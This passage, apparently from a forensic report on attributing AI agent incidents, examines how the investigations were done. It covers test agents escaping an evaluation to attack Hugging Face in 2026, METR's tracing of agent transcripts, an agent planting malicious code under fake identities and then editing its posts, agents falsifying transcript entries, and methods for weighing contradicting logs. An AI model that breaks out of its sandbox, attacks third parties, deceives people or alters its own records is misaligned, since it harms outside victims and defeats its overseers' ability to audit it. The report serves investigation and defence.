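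Chocron and colleagues recognise the danger of surveillance and retaliation, and propose safeguards. Only approved bodies with a legitimate reason could make requests. The provider would check who was asking, limit the number of requests, log them for auditors, and review each case before revealing anybody's identity. It could often deal with the problem without revealing the identity, for example by warning the customer. They also point out that their protocol doesn't require agents to identify themselves all the time. This is a fair reply to anyone who would instead make identity compulsory for every agent, since that would expose far more innocent activity than an occasional search.

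These safeguards still depend heavily on the provider and the auditors. The provider keeps each request secret from the deployer. This secrecy makes sense during an investigation, but a customer who was wrongly searched may never find out, and so may never complain.

To make it harder to search for people by subject, a further rule could require the authority to deposit a hash of its markers with an independent body before planting them. The provider could then refuse any request that didn't match an earlier deposit. A dishonest authority could still deposit a list of sensitive subjects and plant nothing, so the auditors would also need to see the marked text and proof that the agent received it. The rule would also block searches for text that an agent had already read by chance, the only searches that can connect a past act directly to an account. Those would need a separate rule, perhaps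 one that allowed only exact strings from a reply that the victim could prove it had sent.

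## Two investigations of 2026, with and without the agents' own records

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face. The two companies connected their records without a planted marker, after OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had saved. Investigators could then read the agents' own transcripts. In September, the security company Asymmetric Security used only public web records to study other agents, and had to leave much more undecided.

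### Who held the records

The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of how well models can break into software. OpenAI ran the test on computers without direct internet access, but let the agents install software packages through JFrog's program Artifactory. The agents reached the internet by exploiting flaws in Artifactory. They then took over a sandbox (an isolated computing environment) run by a customer of the cloud company Modal, and attacked Hugging Face from there. They also saved files in someone's account on a storage service that OpenAI calls "Organization 1".

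| Party | Part in the incident | Records | What it learned, and when |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | Victim | Its own servers' logs, plus agents' logs copied from the sandbox | Shut the agents out on 13 July; learned of the link to OpenAI on 20 July |
| OpenAI | Deployer, provider and developer | Transcripts, messages the agents left for each other in Artifactory, security alerts | Got an alert on 19 July; made the connection on 20 July |
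| Modal | Host of the sandbox | Any hosting records | Heard from Hugging Face on 13 July |
| Modal's customer | Owner of the sandbox | Whatever the agents left there | Unclear |
| JFrog | Maker of Artifactory | Probably none, since OpenAI ran its own copy | Heard about one flaw on 6 July and others later |
| Organization 1 | Storage service | The saved files, and probably a record of logins | Unclear |

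JFrog's later release notes credit OpenAI with finding eight flaws, according to Willison (2026), in *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion*.

The Modal customer's sandbox was in the same position as Roslan in the Sasser experiment, so if Hugging Face had blamed the sandbox's owner, it would have blamed another victim. Hugging Face recovered some of the agents' logs from the sandbox while stopping the attack, then matched them with its own servers' logs, according to its summary quoted in *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026). Matching these logs was the closest anyone in the case came to the worm method.

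When Hugging Face published its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) on 16 July, it had more than 17,000 recorded events, a timeline, and a list of the credentials that the attacker had touched, but it still didn't know which model was responsible. It suggested either a hosted model whose safeguards somebody had defeated or an open-weight model without restrictions. The attack came from a developer's own test, with some of the usual safeguards turned off.

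### How the two investigations met

OpenAI had earlier warnings. According to OpenAI's technical report of August 2026, a monitoring tool detected scanning inside the research network on 27 June. Staff traced it to an ExploitGym run in which agents were using Artifactory to leave each other messages, but the on-call team advised that the run didn't need to stop. On 5 July, after Artifactory had crashed, staff found that somebody had gained administrator access to it. They replaced it with a fresh copy and resumed the tests on 7 July.

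OpenAI's own agents had attacked Hugging Face, but OpenAI first contacted the company as a worried customer, to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. The technical report dates this contact to 17 July. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) dates it to 16 July, based on a talk that OpenAI gave at a security conference.

On 19 July, an alert about unusual activity in Artifactory led OpenAI's staff to the Organization 1 account. The next day they found Hugging Face credentials among the files there and contacted the company to have them cancelled. Hugging Face had already replaced two of them while responding to its own incident. It also reported that its investigation had found the same Organization 1 account and the network name of OpenAI's Artifactory server.

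The two companies' records matched on the credentials, the account and the server's name. The credentials alone were fairly weak evidence, because the agents had found at least 14 Hugging Face credentials in a public dataset, where anyone else could have taken them. The account added less than it seems to, because OpenAI found the credentials in it, so another attacker who had discovered the account could have matched on both. The server's name was much better evidence, since an unrelated attacker would have had little reason to use OpenAI's internal server.

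Hugging Face may have had that name in its logs for days without recognising it. The connection also depended on OpenAI's staff keeping the agents' files, searching them, and contacting the right company.

On 21 July, OpenAI (2026) announced that two of its models were responsible. It named one as GPT-5.6 Sol and described the other as a more capable "pre-release model", but a week later it said theَ second model was an internal research prototype that was never intended for release.

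### Where the accounts agree and differ

Hugging Face's *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026) came out on 27 July, before OpenAI's technical report. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) came out on the same day as OpenAI's report. It was written by three researchers from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research, an AI safety group. Hugging Face used evidence from the victim's side and the sandbox, while METR and OpenAI used OpenAI's records.

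All times in the table are universal time.

| Matter | Hugging Face | OpenAI | METR | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First message after Artifactory's replacement | None | 8 July, 16:01 | 8 July, about 23:00 on the main board | Probably different events |
| Start of activity in the sandbox | 9 July, 02:28 | 9 July, 08:30 | 9 July, morning | Probably different events |
| Discovery of working credentials | None | 10 July, 09:41; 14 credentials | 10 July, about 09:40; two credentials | Same time, different number |
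| First secrets read from Hugging Face's servers | None | 11 July, 04:38 | 11 July, about 04:40 | Agree |
| First command run on those servers | None | 11 July, 16:07 | 11 July, about 16:00 | Agree |
| End of the attack | 13 July, 14:14 | 13 July | 13 July | Agree |
| Scale | About 17,600 actions in 6,280 clusters | Code run on 41 servers | About 700 agents in the attack; over 70,000 messages and files | Different things |
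| Models | Unknown on 16 July | Mainly the research model, with GPT-5.6 Sol | About 95% and 5% of the agents | Agree |
| Agents' main aim | To steal the test's solutions | In July, to get solutions; in August, also to satisfy the grader | To learn how the test was scored | Differ |

"None" means only that the summary of Hugging Face's account gives no time for the event.

The two large differences in time probably come from different definitions. OpenAI dates the start of activity in the sandbox from the first code an agent ran there. Hugging Face also counted submissions to the test the sandbox was hosting. By 03:32, agents were already sharing instructions for taking over the sandbox, so somebody had probably been probing it before then.

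According to METR, the agent that started the main board created test folders for about seven hours before it wrote to anyone. Seven hours before 23:00 is 16:00, so OpenAI's entry may well refer to the first test folder.

A similar problem affects the first command on Hugging Face's servers. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) quotes an agent that dates its success to 17:24:54, more than an hour after the time the technical report gives for the first command. OpenAI doesn't call this the first success, and several agents repeated the attack, so the quotation probably comes from one of the agents that repeated it. An investigator who had only that agent's transcript might have credited that agent with the first success.

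The counts of actions and messages can't confirm each other. Agents split long files into pieces to post them in Artifactory, so the same store contains either 1.2 million entries or a little over 70,000 messages and files. Hugging Face's total covers only the actions it could recover. Hugging Face's *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion*, an animated replay of the attack, gives it as exactly 17,613. The daily figures in noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* add up to the same number:

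| Date | Actions |
|---|---|
| 9 July | 3,779 |
| 10 July | 1,135 |
| 11 July | 7,677 |
| 12 July | 3,892 |
| 13 July | 1,130 |

The messages in OpenAI's records also peaked on 11 July, which weakly supports the link between the two sets of records. More than a fifth of the actions date from 9 July, the day before the agents found Hugging Face credentials. Most of those probably targeted the Modal customer's sandbox, so the total overstates the number of actions against Hugging Face.

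It also overstates the damage. Fortune (2026) reports that most of the actions failed. It also quotes Hugging Face's Adrien Carreira, who found that every destructive request to the company's cloud services included a setting that made the service simulate the action. If a log omitted that setting, the requests would look like sabotage.

Schneier compares the intrusion to the Morris worm, another experiment that escaped from the lab. The comparison helps in judging intent but not much in forensics, because hundreds of agents in this intrusion were writing their own commands. Hugging Face's summary refers to "the agent" throughout. The company could describe the attack well enough without knowing how many instances were behind it, but it couldn't have identified any of them.

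The disagreement about the agents' aim is the most useful because it shows what the transcripts added. Hugging Face inferred that the agents wanted to steal solutions. This was reasonable, because the only customer content the agents accessed was five datasets that seemed to relate to ExploitGym or a similar test. But METR found from the agents' reasoning that many could already produce the answer they needed. These agents wrongly believed that a grader would reject it unless they had obtained it in the intended way. They hoped that Hugging Face's files would reveal how the grader worked, and an agent with that aim would have taken much the same files as one trying to steal solutions.

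### Tracing messages to transcripts

METR's team first worked with about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion, such as references to the sandbox or to Hugging Face's internal systems. To find out how much was missing, the team took 100 random messages from the agents' message board and looked for the transcript of the agent that wrote each one. Fifteen of the messages concerned the Hugging Face attack, and the team found the author of only three.

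Three out of 15 is a rough estimate, compatible with a true share from about 4% to 48%. OpenAI repeated the test with about 300 messages that were clearly about the attack and found the source of 25% of them. Allowing for matches the search had missed, it estimated that roughly 30% of the activity was in the original transcripts.

It isn't clear why the selection missed so much, since the message board's name was one of the signs OpenAI had searched for. Perhaps a transcript needed several signs to qualify, or the search covered only some of the runs. Nobody could have measured the gap from the transcripts alone, but the message board served as a second log that the team could sample to test how complete the first was. The same check would be possible whenever two parties should have recorded the same events.

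OpenAI then selected transcripts a second time, using a simpler rule. It took every ExploitGym transcript from 7 to 13 July that contained the board's name followed by the two letters that agents put at the start of their messages. This produced 1,196 transcripts, bringing the total to about 1,300. The team took another 100 random messages and told an AI analyst to search the transcripts exhaustively for the action that had written each one.

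| Result | Messages |
|---|---|
| Found the agent and the exact action | 93 |
| Found the probable agent, but its transcript ended before the message | 3 |
| Found the agent, but a reset had erased that period from its transcript | 2 |
| Found the probable agent, but not the action, for unknown reasons | 1 |
| Found the agent that had probably written a script that sent the message | 1 |
| Found no agent | 1 |

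These rows add up to 101. METR's text gives six messages with a known agent but no exact action, but the table lists seven. One message may be counted in two rows, because METR describes one of the three late messages as the output of a program an agent had left running, which also fits the row for scripts. The error doesn't affect the 93.

The two messages in the third row came from the same agent. When an agent's container (the isolated environment where it runs commands) resets to an earlier state, the agent and its transcript lose the most recent activity. The board still had this agent's messages after the agent and its transcript had lost them, and when the agent later saw them there, it didn't remember sending them.

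METR concludes that the agents in its transcripts produced well over 95% of the activity on the board. One failure in 100 is slightly too weak to support that conclusion, since the true failure rate could be about 5%. METR more cautiously estimates that the transcripts contain a bit over 90% of the activity itself.

The board was also incomplete. OpenAI estimates that it held at least 95% of the messages that agents exchanged through Artifactory, and some agents also shared files elsewhere. If the board held 95% of the Artifactory messages, and 93% of those on the board match an exact action, investigators could trace about 88% of all Artifactory messages to an action.

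The test measured how often the search found an author, but not how often it found the wrong one. An analyst told to keep looking until it finds a match may eventually accept a bad one. METR could have checked this by mixing in messages that no agent had written. False matches were probably rare, though, because most messages contained technical details and a name that the agent had chosen for itself.

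Those names were useful but confusing. The agent that started the main board called itself PHASEONE10841, and another agent with the same task later took a similar name. The METR team first thought "PHASEONE" was a stage of the project and learned only on its third visit that it was an agent's name. Nineteen identities began to sign messages cryptographically on 13 July, which let a reader check whether two messages came from the holder of the same key. They signed only 429 messages that day, too few and too late to help much in investigating the attack.

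Once the messages were traced, METR could attribute some of the main steps to particular agents. One agent, 38148c, found the Hugging Face credentials and later discovered how to read secret files from the company's servers. Another, JAN183411, was the first to run a command on those servers. METR attributes the attack as a whole to roughly 700 agents, which makes it harder to determine what any one of them caused.

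This is attribution to an instance, which Hugging Face's logs couldn't provide. But METR worked from OpenAI's records and relied on the two companies' timelines for some details of what happened inside Hugging Face. A complete reconstruction like the Sasser study's would match each of Hugging Face's 17,613 actions to a tool call in a particular transcript, but nobody seems to have published one.

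### Rebuilding the missing times

The transcripts had approximate start and end times but no times for individual actions. OpenAI told METR's team it couldn't reconstruct the action times within the available time and computing power. The team therefore looked for moments when an agent had received the time, for example by running a command that prints the date or from a web server's reply. These were time anchors of the kind Vanini and colleagues describe.

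The team estimated the times in between by assuming that every entry in a transcript took equally long. If entry *i* happened at time *t*ᵢ and entry *j* at time *t*ⱼ, then the estimated time of an entry *k* between them is

*t*ₖ = *t*ᵢ + (*t*ⱼ − *t*ᵢ) × (*k* − *i*) / (*j* − *i*)

Suppose an agent checked the clock at entry 100 (14:00) and again at entry 160 (14:10). The formula puts entry 130 at 14:05. But if a single command soon after entry 100 took eight minutes, entry 130 happened at about 14:09.

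To test the method, the team hid known times one at a time and estimated each from its neighbours. In about 139,000 tests, the median error was about 12 seconds. 90% of the errors were no more than about a minute and 99.8% were within five minutes, but the largest was about nine hours.

These figures probably overstate the method's accuracy. Agents tended to check the time in bursts, so a hidden time usually had a known time close by, while many of the actions that mattered had none. METR acknowledges this and warns that estimates near the start or end of a transcript could be hours off. OpenAI also supplied the exact times of 20 actions. Ten had known times in the transcripts, which were accurate to within a few seconds. The other ten fell between known times, and the estimates for them were accurate to within a few minutes.

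With an error of a few minutes, investigators can still date the stages of a four-day attack, but they can't tell which of two agents tried something first if both did so within minutes of each other. METR found one event that seemed to happen before the main message board existed, and concluded that the event's timing, order or classification was wrong.

The size of the error would also matter when matching the transcripts with Hugging Face's log. On 11 July, Hugging Face recorded an action about every 11 seconds on average. An estimated time accurate to within 12 seconds either way would leave about two possible matches, while one accurate only to within three minutes would leave 32, and more during the busiest hours. The investigator would need to compare the text of the commands as well.

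### The limits of METR's access

The METR team spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. OpenAI had planned for two days and invited the team back after it reported gaps in the data. Without the later visits, METR would have published an account based on less than a third of the activity.

OpenAI also set the limits of the investigation, which covered 26 June to 13 July. This left out the agents' earlier message boards, their later attack on OpenAI's own systems, and the question of whether they had used the board to attack anyone else. The team couldn't search OpenAI's systems directly and had to ask for each dataset. It also couldn't run the main model, because OpenAI had blocked access to it after the incident, so it couldn't do the replays that Sardianos and colleagues require for a claim about causes.

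OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the report. For example, METR quoted more than 100 excerpts from the agents' reasoning in a private version, but OpenAI allowed only thirty in the published one, so METR paraphrased some of the others. METR states that, except where noted, OpenAI removed nothing important to the report's conclusions, but readers cannot check this.

Some evidence from before the attack was missing. According to METR, the agents' earlier messages were erased when OpenAI replaced Artifactory on 6 July. METR's team saw only one transcript from before that date and relied on OpenAI's assurance that nothing critical was missing. But OpenAI staff preserved the old Artifactory's storage on 5 July, according to the company's technical report, so the messages may survive in that copy.

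The surviving records weren't entirely reliable either, since about 7% of the transcripts contained entries that agents had falsified, mostly in small tests.

The team also had far too much text to read. Many transcripts were millions of tokens long, so AI analysts did most of the work, producing more than a thousand pages of analysis at a cost of about $400,000 in computing credits. One analyst missed a large part of the data when preparing a chart, and the team didn't notice for some time. Another invented differences between two sets of transcripts.

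The analysts ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that took part in the attack. METR found that they often adopted the viewpoint of the agent whose transcript they were reading. One described how an agent submitted malicious code under an innocent label, without making clear that this was deceptive. METR saw no sign that the analysts lied, but wasn't confident it would have noticed. Using a model from another company for some of the work would have been a useful check. Hugging Face used an open-weight model, GLM-5.2, for its analysis after the safeguards on hosted models blocked its requests.

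### An investigation from public records

Majid, Sosnoski and colleagues at Asymmetric Security had none of these transcripts for *Rogue Agents Investigation* (2026). They spent 48 hours investigating reports that OpenAI's agents had been probing government and other websites between March and September 2026. They used public sources such as archived web requests, published reports from a web page scanning service, and a saved copy of a wiki message.

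These sources were enough to show what some of the agents were looking for. Many searched for health and prescription figures from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, a government statistics agency. Others looked for trade figures from the United Nations or data about American universities. Majid and colleagues inferred that the agents had research tasks, possibly as part of an evaluation, and that they tried other routes when they couldn't get the data.

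The records also show that agents reached test versions of several websites, including the Australian agency's. As far as the researchers know, all the data the agents got there was already public. Agents asked other sites for files that might have revealed private settings, and one tried to make a U.S. Department of Education database return more records than it should. The researchers found no evidence that any of these attempts succeeded.

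Like the Blaster attacker's OPEN entry, an archived request shows only an attempt. The websites' own logs, if the owners kept them, could show whether the servers returned anything, but Majid and colleagues didn't have those logs. Some of the agents' methods had also left records that had since been erased or that outsiders couldn't access. The researchers therefore couldn't rule out that agents had obtained sensitive data.

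The researchers also could not estimate how much they were missing. METR could draw a random sample from the message board and count the messages it failed to trace, but nobody has a complete list of these agents' public requests. The researchers could have found nearly all of them or very few, so finding no successful theft in 48 hours is weak evidence that there wasn't one.

The link to OpenAI is harder to establish from this evidence, because an archived request or a scan report doesn't normally identify the company whose agent made it. The study began with reports that the agents were OpenAI's. The wiki message came from a user called ResearchHelperY, a name anyone could have chosen. In the Hugging Face case, the investigators could confirm the connection from the name of OpenAI's server and the company's own files.

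Searches in December 2026 found no reply from OpenAI to the study. In an update two months before the study, OpenAI reported that its models had used exposed credentials to get into a small number of accounts on other services, including a few during other evaluations. It also said it had found nothing else as serious as the Hugging Face attack. These statements leave open whether its agents probed the Australian sites.

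If OpenAI still has the transcripts, it could probably settle the question by searching them for the exact text of the agents' programs that appear in the public scan reports. Even a program of a few lines is much more distinctive than a web address. A match would identify the instance as well as the company, but a failure to find one would mean little unless outsiders could check the search.

### Telling different companies' agents apart

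Agents from different companies can behave in similar ways, so behaviour alone is poor evidence of whose they are. The *Incident Report* from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, describes an example from late July 2026. AISI gave agents running on seven models a simulated network to break into, with access to the real internet. In ten of 122 runs, an agent took unauthorised actions against real people or organisations, 19 in all.

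| Model | Runs | Runs with such actions | Actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |

AISI could fill in such a table because it was the deployer and knew which model it had used in every run. The people affected by the agents' actions had much less information. In the most serious case, a Mythos 5 agent tried to get malicious code into an open-source project on GitHub and created several fake identities to persuade the project's maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused. When somebody publicly challenged the code, the agent edited its earlier posts to make them look harmless.

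GitHub's records of those identities could connect the posts to accounts, but one person or agent can have many accounts. Agents also shared accounts in this case, because one left instructions for reusing its accounts and later agents found and used them. If those later agents had run on another company's model, the same account would have contained work by both companies' models. An investigator should check whether a change in the account's behaviour coincides with the start of a new run. The fake identities also wrote a fair amount of prose, which a classifier like Pasquini and colleagues' might be able to link to a model.

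AISI's figures can't replace that kind of evidence. Mythos 5 acted outside its task in 21% of its runs and GPT-5.6 Sol in 3%, but those rates don't justify seven-to-one odds that Mythos 5 was behind a similar incident, even if the two models were equally common. The runs weren't independent, because most of the actions came from one agent's sustained effort and later agents used what earlier ones had left behind. The rates also come from a single test, with some of the usual safeguards turned off.

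Both the Mythos 5 agents and OpenAI's ExploitGym agents left notes for other agents. ResearchHelperY's message, which asked for Australian prescription data and ways to retrieve it, would fit either company's agents.

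## Deciding between logs that contradict each other

Hugging Face's times and totals differed from OpenAI's mostly because the two companies counted different things. An investigator should rule out ordinary explanations like this before concluding that somebody falsified a log. Checking each cause in the table requires a different additional record.

| Cause | How it might look in the bookshop case | Further record that would help |
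|---|---|---|
| Missing entry | A's agent deleted the catalogue, but A's log has no deletion | Sequence numbers with a gap, or a separate recorder such as A's firewall |
| Clock error | B's entry is 90 seconds later than the shop's | Another event that both parties logged, such as a purchase |
| Different names for one agent | The shop has a program's name and B has a run number | B's settings for that run, including the name its software sends |
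| Different units of counting | The shop counts one deletion and B counts 300 deleted products | The original entries, counted again by one rule |
| Shared or stolen credential | The shop's log has A's access token, but A's agents were idle | The address behind each use of the token, and P's records for A's account |
| False entry | Somebody added a deletion request to the shop's log afterwards | A copy that another machine received at the time |

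*Error, Uncertainty, and Loss in Digital Evidence* (Casey, 2002) gives real examples of several of these. In a harassment case, a login record seemed to show that the main suspect was connected during one of the acts, but the computer had failed to record a logout, so the session appeared to last more than five days. A separate record of running programs showed none under the suspect's account at that time and implicated another user. The missing logout entry had incriminated somebody who was probably innocent, although people usually expect missing entries to protect the guilty.

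Casey also measured how many entries were missing from one log. A router at Yale University sent summaries of network connections to a collecting machine, using a method that doesn't resend lost data. In 15 minutes on an April evening in 2002, the collector received 206,760 summaries and missed 179,520, or 46% of the total. Early that morning it had missed none. A device that limited traffic between the two machines caused the losses. Casey could count them only because the router numbered what it sent.

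False entries were easy to make on the Unix computers of the time. Casey wrote a short program that added a message with an invented date to the main system log, without needing an administrator's password. The forged entry is dated April but sits between two entries from 6 May, so a reader can tell that the date is wrong. This clue would be missing if the forger had used the current time.

Credentials and addresses are harder, because several accurate logs can agree on them and still point to the wrong person. Casey describes a search of a suspected hacker's home in California, where officers found only a hijacked computer and its owner. More logs with the same address wouldn't have helped them identify the hacker.

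### Weighing an accusation against a missing entry

If no further record exists, the investigator has to weigh the logs as they are. The usual tool is the likelihood ratio, which compares how probable a finding is under two explanations:

likelihood ratio = P(finding if A acted) / P(finding if B acted)

The investigator starts with the odds that A acted, before looking at any logs, and multiplies them by the ratio for each finding.

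Suppose the shop issues an access token to each company whose agents visit, and its log of the deletion contains A's token. Suppose also that only A or B could have done it, and the investigator has no prior reason to suspect one more than the other, so the odds start at 1. All figures in this example are invented.

If A acted, the chance that the shop's log would contain A's token is 95%. If B acted, the chance is only 5%, because B would have needed to obtain the token. The likelihood ratio is 0.95/0.05 = 19.

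A's log has no deletion. If B acted, that is exactly what A's log should look like, so the probability is 1. If A acted, the log must have missed a real action. Suppose it does that 2% of the time. The ratio is then 0.02, and the odds that A acted are

1 × 19 × 0.02 = 0.38

which is a probability of 0.38/1.38, or about 28%. A looks fairly innocent.

If A's agent could edit the log, the investigator might put the chance that the log misses a real action at 50%. The odds that A's agent took the action would then be 19 × 0.5 = 9.5, a probability of about 90%. Both logs contain the same entries as before, but the investigator has less reason to trust that A's log is complete. The lack of an entry counts in A's favour only as far as the log is protected. Here the investigator should favour A's innocence only if the log misses fewer than 1 in 19 real actions, or about 5%. If the log would never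 have recorded the action, the lack of an entry is not evidence either way, and the probability that A's agent took the action stays at 95%.

An ordinary fault can do as much damage as an agent that edits its log. At the Yale collector's evening rate of 46%, A's probability would also be about 90%. A could estimate its rate of accidental loss by sending harmless test requests, preferably under the same load as that afternoon, and counting how many reach the log. But this test wouldn't reveal how often an agent removes entries on purpose.

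The chance that B would have used A's token is also uncertain. The table gives the probability that A acted, for several values of both figures.

| Chance that A's log misses a real action | B uses A's token 1% of the time | 5% | 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 66% | 28% | 9% |
| 20% | 95% | 79% | 49% |
| 50% | 98% | 90% | 70% |
| 100% | 99% | 95% | 83% |

An entry in B's log could matter more than either of these. Suppose B's log contains a matching deletion command. Such an entry would appear 98% of the time if B acted and, through an accidental match, 1% of the time if A did. Finding it multiplies the odds that A acted rather than B by 0.01/0.98, or about 0.01. The probability that A acted falls to 0.4% if A's log is reliable and to 9% if A's agent could edit that log. B also has little reason to invent an entry that incriminates itself, though an intruder might invent one.

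### Two logs from one source

The ratios can be multiplied only if the findings are independent given who acted. Suppose the hosting company also recorded the deletion with A's token. If the investigator treats this record as a second independent finding, the odds become 19 × 19 × 0.02 = 7.2, and A's probability rises from 28% to 88%.

But perhaps the hosting company simply copies the shop's log every minute. Its record would then match the shop's whether A or B had acted. The correct ratio for a second finding is

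P(second finding if A acted, given the first) / P(second finding if B acted, given the first)

and for a perfect copy this is 1/1. A's probability stays at 28%.

The same mistake can clear a guilty party. If A produces a transcript and a runtime log, and neither records the deletion, the investigator might multiply 0.02 by 0.02 and conclude that the probability that A did it is under 1%. But the agent's software may write both files, and anything done by a script that runs after the agent exits would be missing from both. A firewall log from a separate machine would be a much better second source.

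A copy can still help show whether someone tampered with a log. If the hosting company received its copy a minute after the deletion, and that copy matches the shop's log on Friday, the shop probably didn't add the entry later. But we still can't tell from the copy whether B used A's token to make the deletion.

### Casey's certainty scale

Many investigators won't want to calculate anything. For them, Casey proposed a scale of seven levels.

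| Level | Condition of the evidence | Description |
|---|---|---|
| C0 | It contradicts known facts | Incorrect |
| C1 | It is highly questionable, for example because of signs of tampering | Highly uncertain |
| C2 | There is one source, without protection against tampering | Somewhat uncertain |
| C3 | The source is harder to tamper with, but there is too little evidence for a firm conclusion, or there are unexplained inconsistencies | Possible |
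| C4 | The evidence is protected, or several independent unprotected sources agree | Probable |
| C5 | Several independent, protected sources agree, with small uncertainties such as clock error or data loss | Almost certain |
| C6 | The evidence is tamper-proof and unquestionable | Certain |

Casey thought no digital evidence had yet reached C6. An ordinary system log entry is at C2 and a cryptographically signed one is at C4, but a signed entry drops to C1 if there is a sign that somebody has compromised the log. The levels apply to data rather than conclusions, since people can draw a false conclusion from reliable data.

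The scale rightly gives great weight to protection and independence, but it is less useful when logs contradict each other. Casey lowers the level to C3 when sources conflict. A's log and the shop's are each already below that, at C2, and a conflict between them can't make either more reliable. The scale also doesn't help the investigator choose between them. In a set of lecture slides, *Handling Error and Uncertainty in Forensic Computing*, Casey (2025) instead asks how well the evidence fits different possible causes, which is the idea behind the likelihood ratio.

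### Bayesian networks

A real case may have dozens of findings, many of them dependent on each other. An investigator can keep track of them with a Bayesian network, a diagram in which arrows lead from each claim to the traces it would leave. Each trace has a table of probabilities. When the investigator enters a finding, software updates the probability of every connected claim.

Kwan, Chow and colleagues (2008), in *Reasoning About Evidence Using Bayesian Networks*, applied this to a Hong Kong case in which a court convicted a man of sharing a pirated film over BitTorrent, a file-sharing network. The main claim was that his computer was the film's original source. They divided this claim into five steps, such as copying the film from a disc and sending a link file to newsgroups, and listed the traces of each step. They surveyed 31 police and customs staff to estimate how often these traces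 appear.

With every trace present, the network gave a probability of 92.54%. Media reports of the trial suggested that investigators hadn't found the link file or certain browser cookies. Marking both as absent lowered the figure only to 92.27%, because the other traces already supported the same steps. (The paper's abstract gives 92.7%, probably a misprint.)

The result depends heavily on two figures for which the paper gives no source. For each step, Kwan and colleagues assumed a probability of 0.6 if the computer was the original source and 0.35 if it wasn't. Even if investigators had proved all five steps beyond doubt, the probability would have been

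0.6⁵ / (0.6⁵ + 0.35⁵) ≈ 94%

ignoring a small allowance for "uncertain" answers. With 0.8 and 0.15 instead, it would have been 99.98%. The survey could hardly affect this limit, because it concerned the traces.

Critics of such networks object to this. In *Digital evidence exceptionalism?*, Biedermann and Kotsoglou (2020) quote Graeme Horsman's argument that, without statistics on past cases, any such figure is "arguably arbitrary and therefore meaningless and unreliable". Horsman proposed describing certainty in words instead.

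Biedermann and Kotsoglou reply that a personal probability isn't a guess, because the expert has to justify it, preferably from published data or experiments, and document the reasons. The expert should also test how much the result changes when the probability is changed. Biedermann and Kotsoglou object to verbal scales like Horsman's because an expert who uses one states how certain the conclusion is, which is for the court to decide.

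Vink (2025), in *Follow the trace*, adds that experts already make these judgements in their heads, and that a network only makes them explicit. Vink's invented case resembles the bookshop case. Somebody downloaded illegal files to Mr X's computer, and Mr X blames an intruder with remote access. The computer has a remote-access program but no logs of its use that day, and Vink enters this absence as a finding. Together, the findings are 1,428 times as probable if Mr X downloaded the files as they are if an intruder did. This ratio rises only to 1,477 if the computer is assumed to be well protected, and falls only to 1,363 if it is assumed to be badly protected. Vink concedes that some inputs, such as where an intruder would choose to put the files, may lie outside a forensic expert's field.

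The reply is a convincing argument for writing the numbers down, but the numbers may still be wrong. In *Sensitivity Analysis of Bayesian Networks Used in Forensic Investigations*, Kwan, Overill and colleagues found that small changes in the inputs had little effect on their conclusions about another case, which involved Yahoo! email. In *Multi-Parameter Sensitivity Analysis of a Bayesian Network from a Digital Forensic Investigation*, Overill, Zhang and Chow (2012) changed several inputs at once and generally confirmed this. But the difference between a log that misses 2% of actions and one that an agent can edit isn't small. If A's probability could be anywhere from 28% to 90%, the investigator should report that range and look for a better record.

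### What signed logs add

A record is better if its keeper can't change it without being detected. In *PeerReview*, Haeberlen, Kouznetsov and Druschel (2007) designed a system in which each machine logs the messages it sends and receives in a hash chain, which makes later changes detectable. When a machine sends a message, it attaches a signed statement that commits it to the new log entry and all earlier ones. The receiver logs the message and returns its own signed statement. Neither machine can later drop the entry without contradicting its own signature.

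Other machines, called witnesses, collect these statements and check that each machine has kept a single log, rather than different versions for different parties. They also run a reference copy of each machine's software on the logged inputs and compare its outputs with those in the log.

PeerReview calls a machine "exposed" when there is proof that it misbehaved, and "suspected" when it hasn't acknowledged a message or answered a challenge. A suspected machine can clear itself by responding. A "correct" machine is one that follows its protocol. The system's guarantees are:

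- **Accuracy:** No correct machine ever exposes another correct machine, or suspects one forever.
- **Completeness for ignored messages:** If a machine never acknowledges a message from a correct machine, every correct machine eventually suspects it forever.
- **Completeness for bad messages:** If a machine breaks the protocol in a way that affects a correct machine, every correct machine eventually exposes, or forever suspects, at least one faulty "accomplice". Accomplices are the machines that sent messages resulting from the bad one.

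The last guarantee promises to find somebody at fault, though not necessarily the machine that started the trouble. All three depend on six conditions:

1. Each machine's checked software is deterministic, so the same inputs always produce the same outputs.
2. A message between correct machines eventually arrives if the sender resends it often enough.
3. Nobody can defeat the hash function.
4. Each machine has a signing key tied to a unique identity, and faulty machines can't forge a correct machine's signature.
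5. Every machine has access to reference copies of the others' software, which can save and restore their state.
6. Each machine and its witnesses include at least one correct machine. Otherwise its faults may go undetected.

Language models aren't deterministic in practice, so nobody could check an agent by replaying all of it. A deployer could instead log the model's replies as inputs and let witnesses replay only the ordinary software around them. But PeerReview can't detect false inputs. Haeberlen and colleagues give the example of a weather station that reports a light breeze as a gale. A deployer could similarly falsify the model's replies, unless the provider signed them too.

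"Faulty" also means breaking a protocol, not causing harm. If B's software allowed run 27 to delete files, a replay would show no fault. The bookshop would still have B's signature on the deletion request, and that may be all it needs.

### When a contradiction identifies the faulty party

If A and the shop both used PeerReview, some contradictions would identify who was at fault.

| Contradiction | Result |
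|---|---|
| The shop has A's signed statement for a deletion request, but A's log doesn't contain the request | Exposes A |
| The shop's log has a request from A without A's valid signature | Exposes the shop, because the system doesn't allow such an entry |
| A has signed two statements that can't belong to the same log | Exposes A |
| The shop says it sent a reply, but A hasn't acknowledged it | A is suspected until it responds |
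| A claims that its model ordered something else, and nobody else recorded the model's reply | Exposes nobody |

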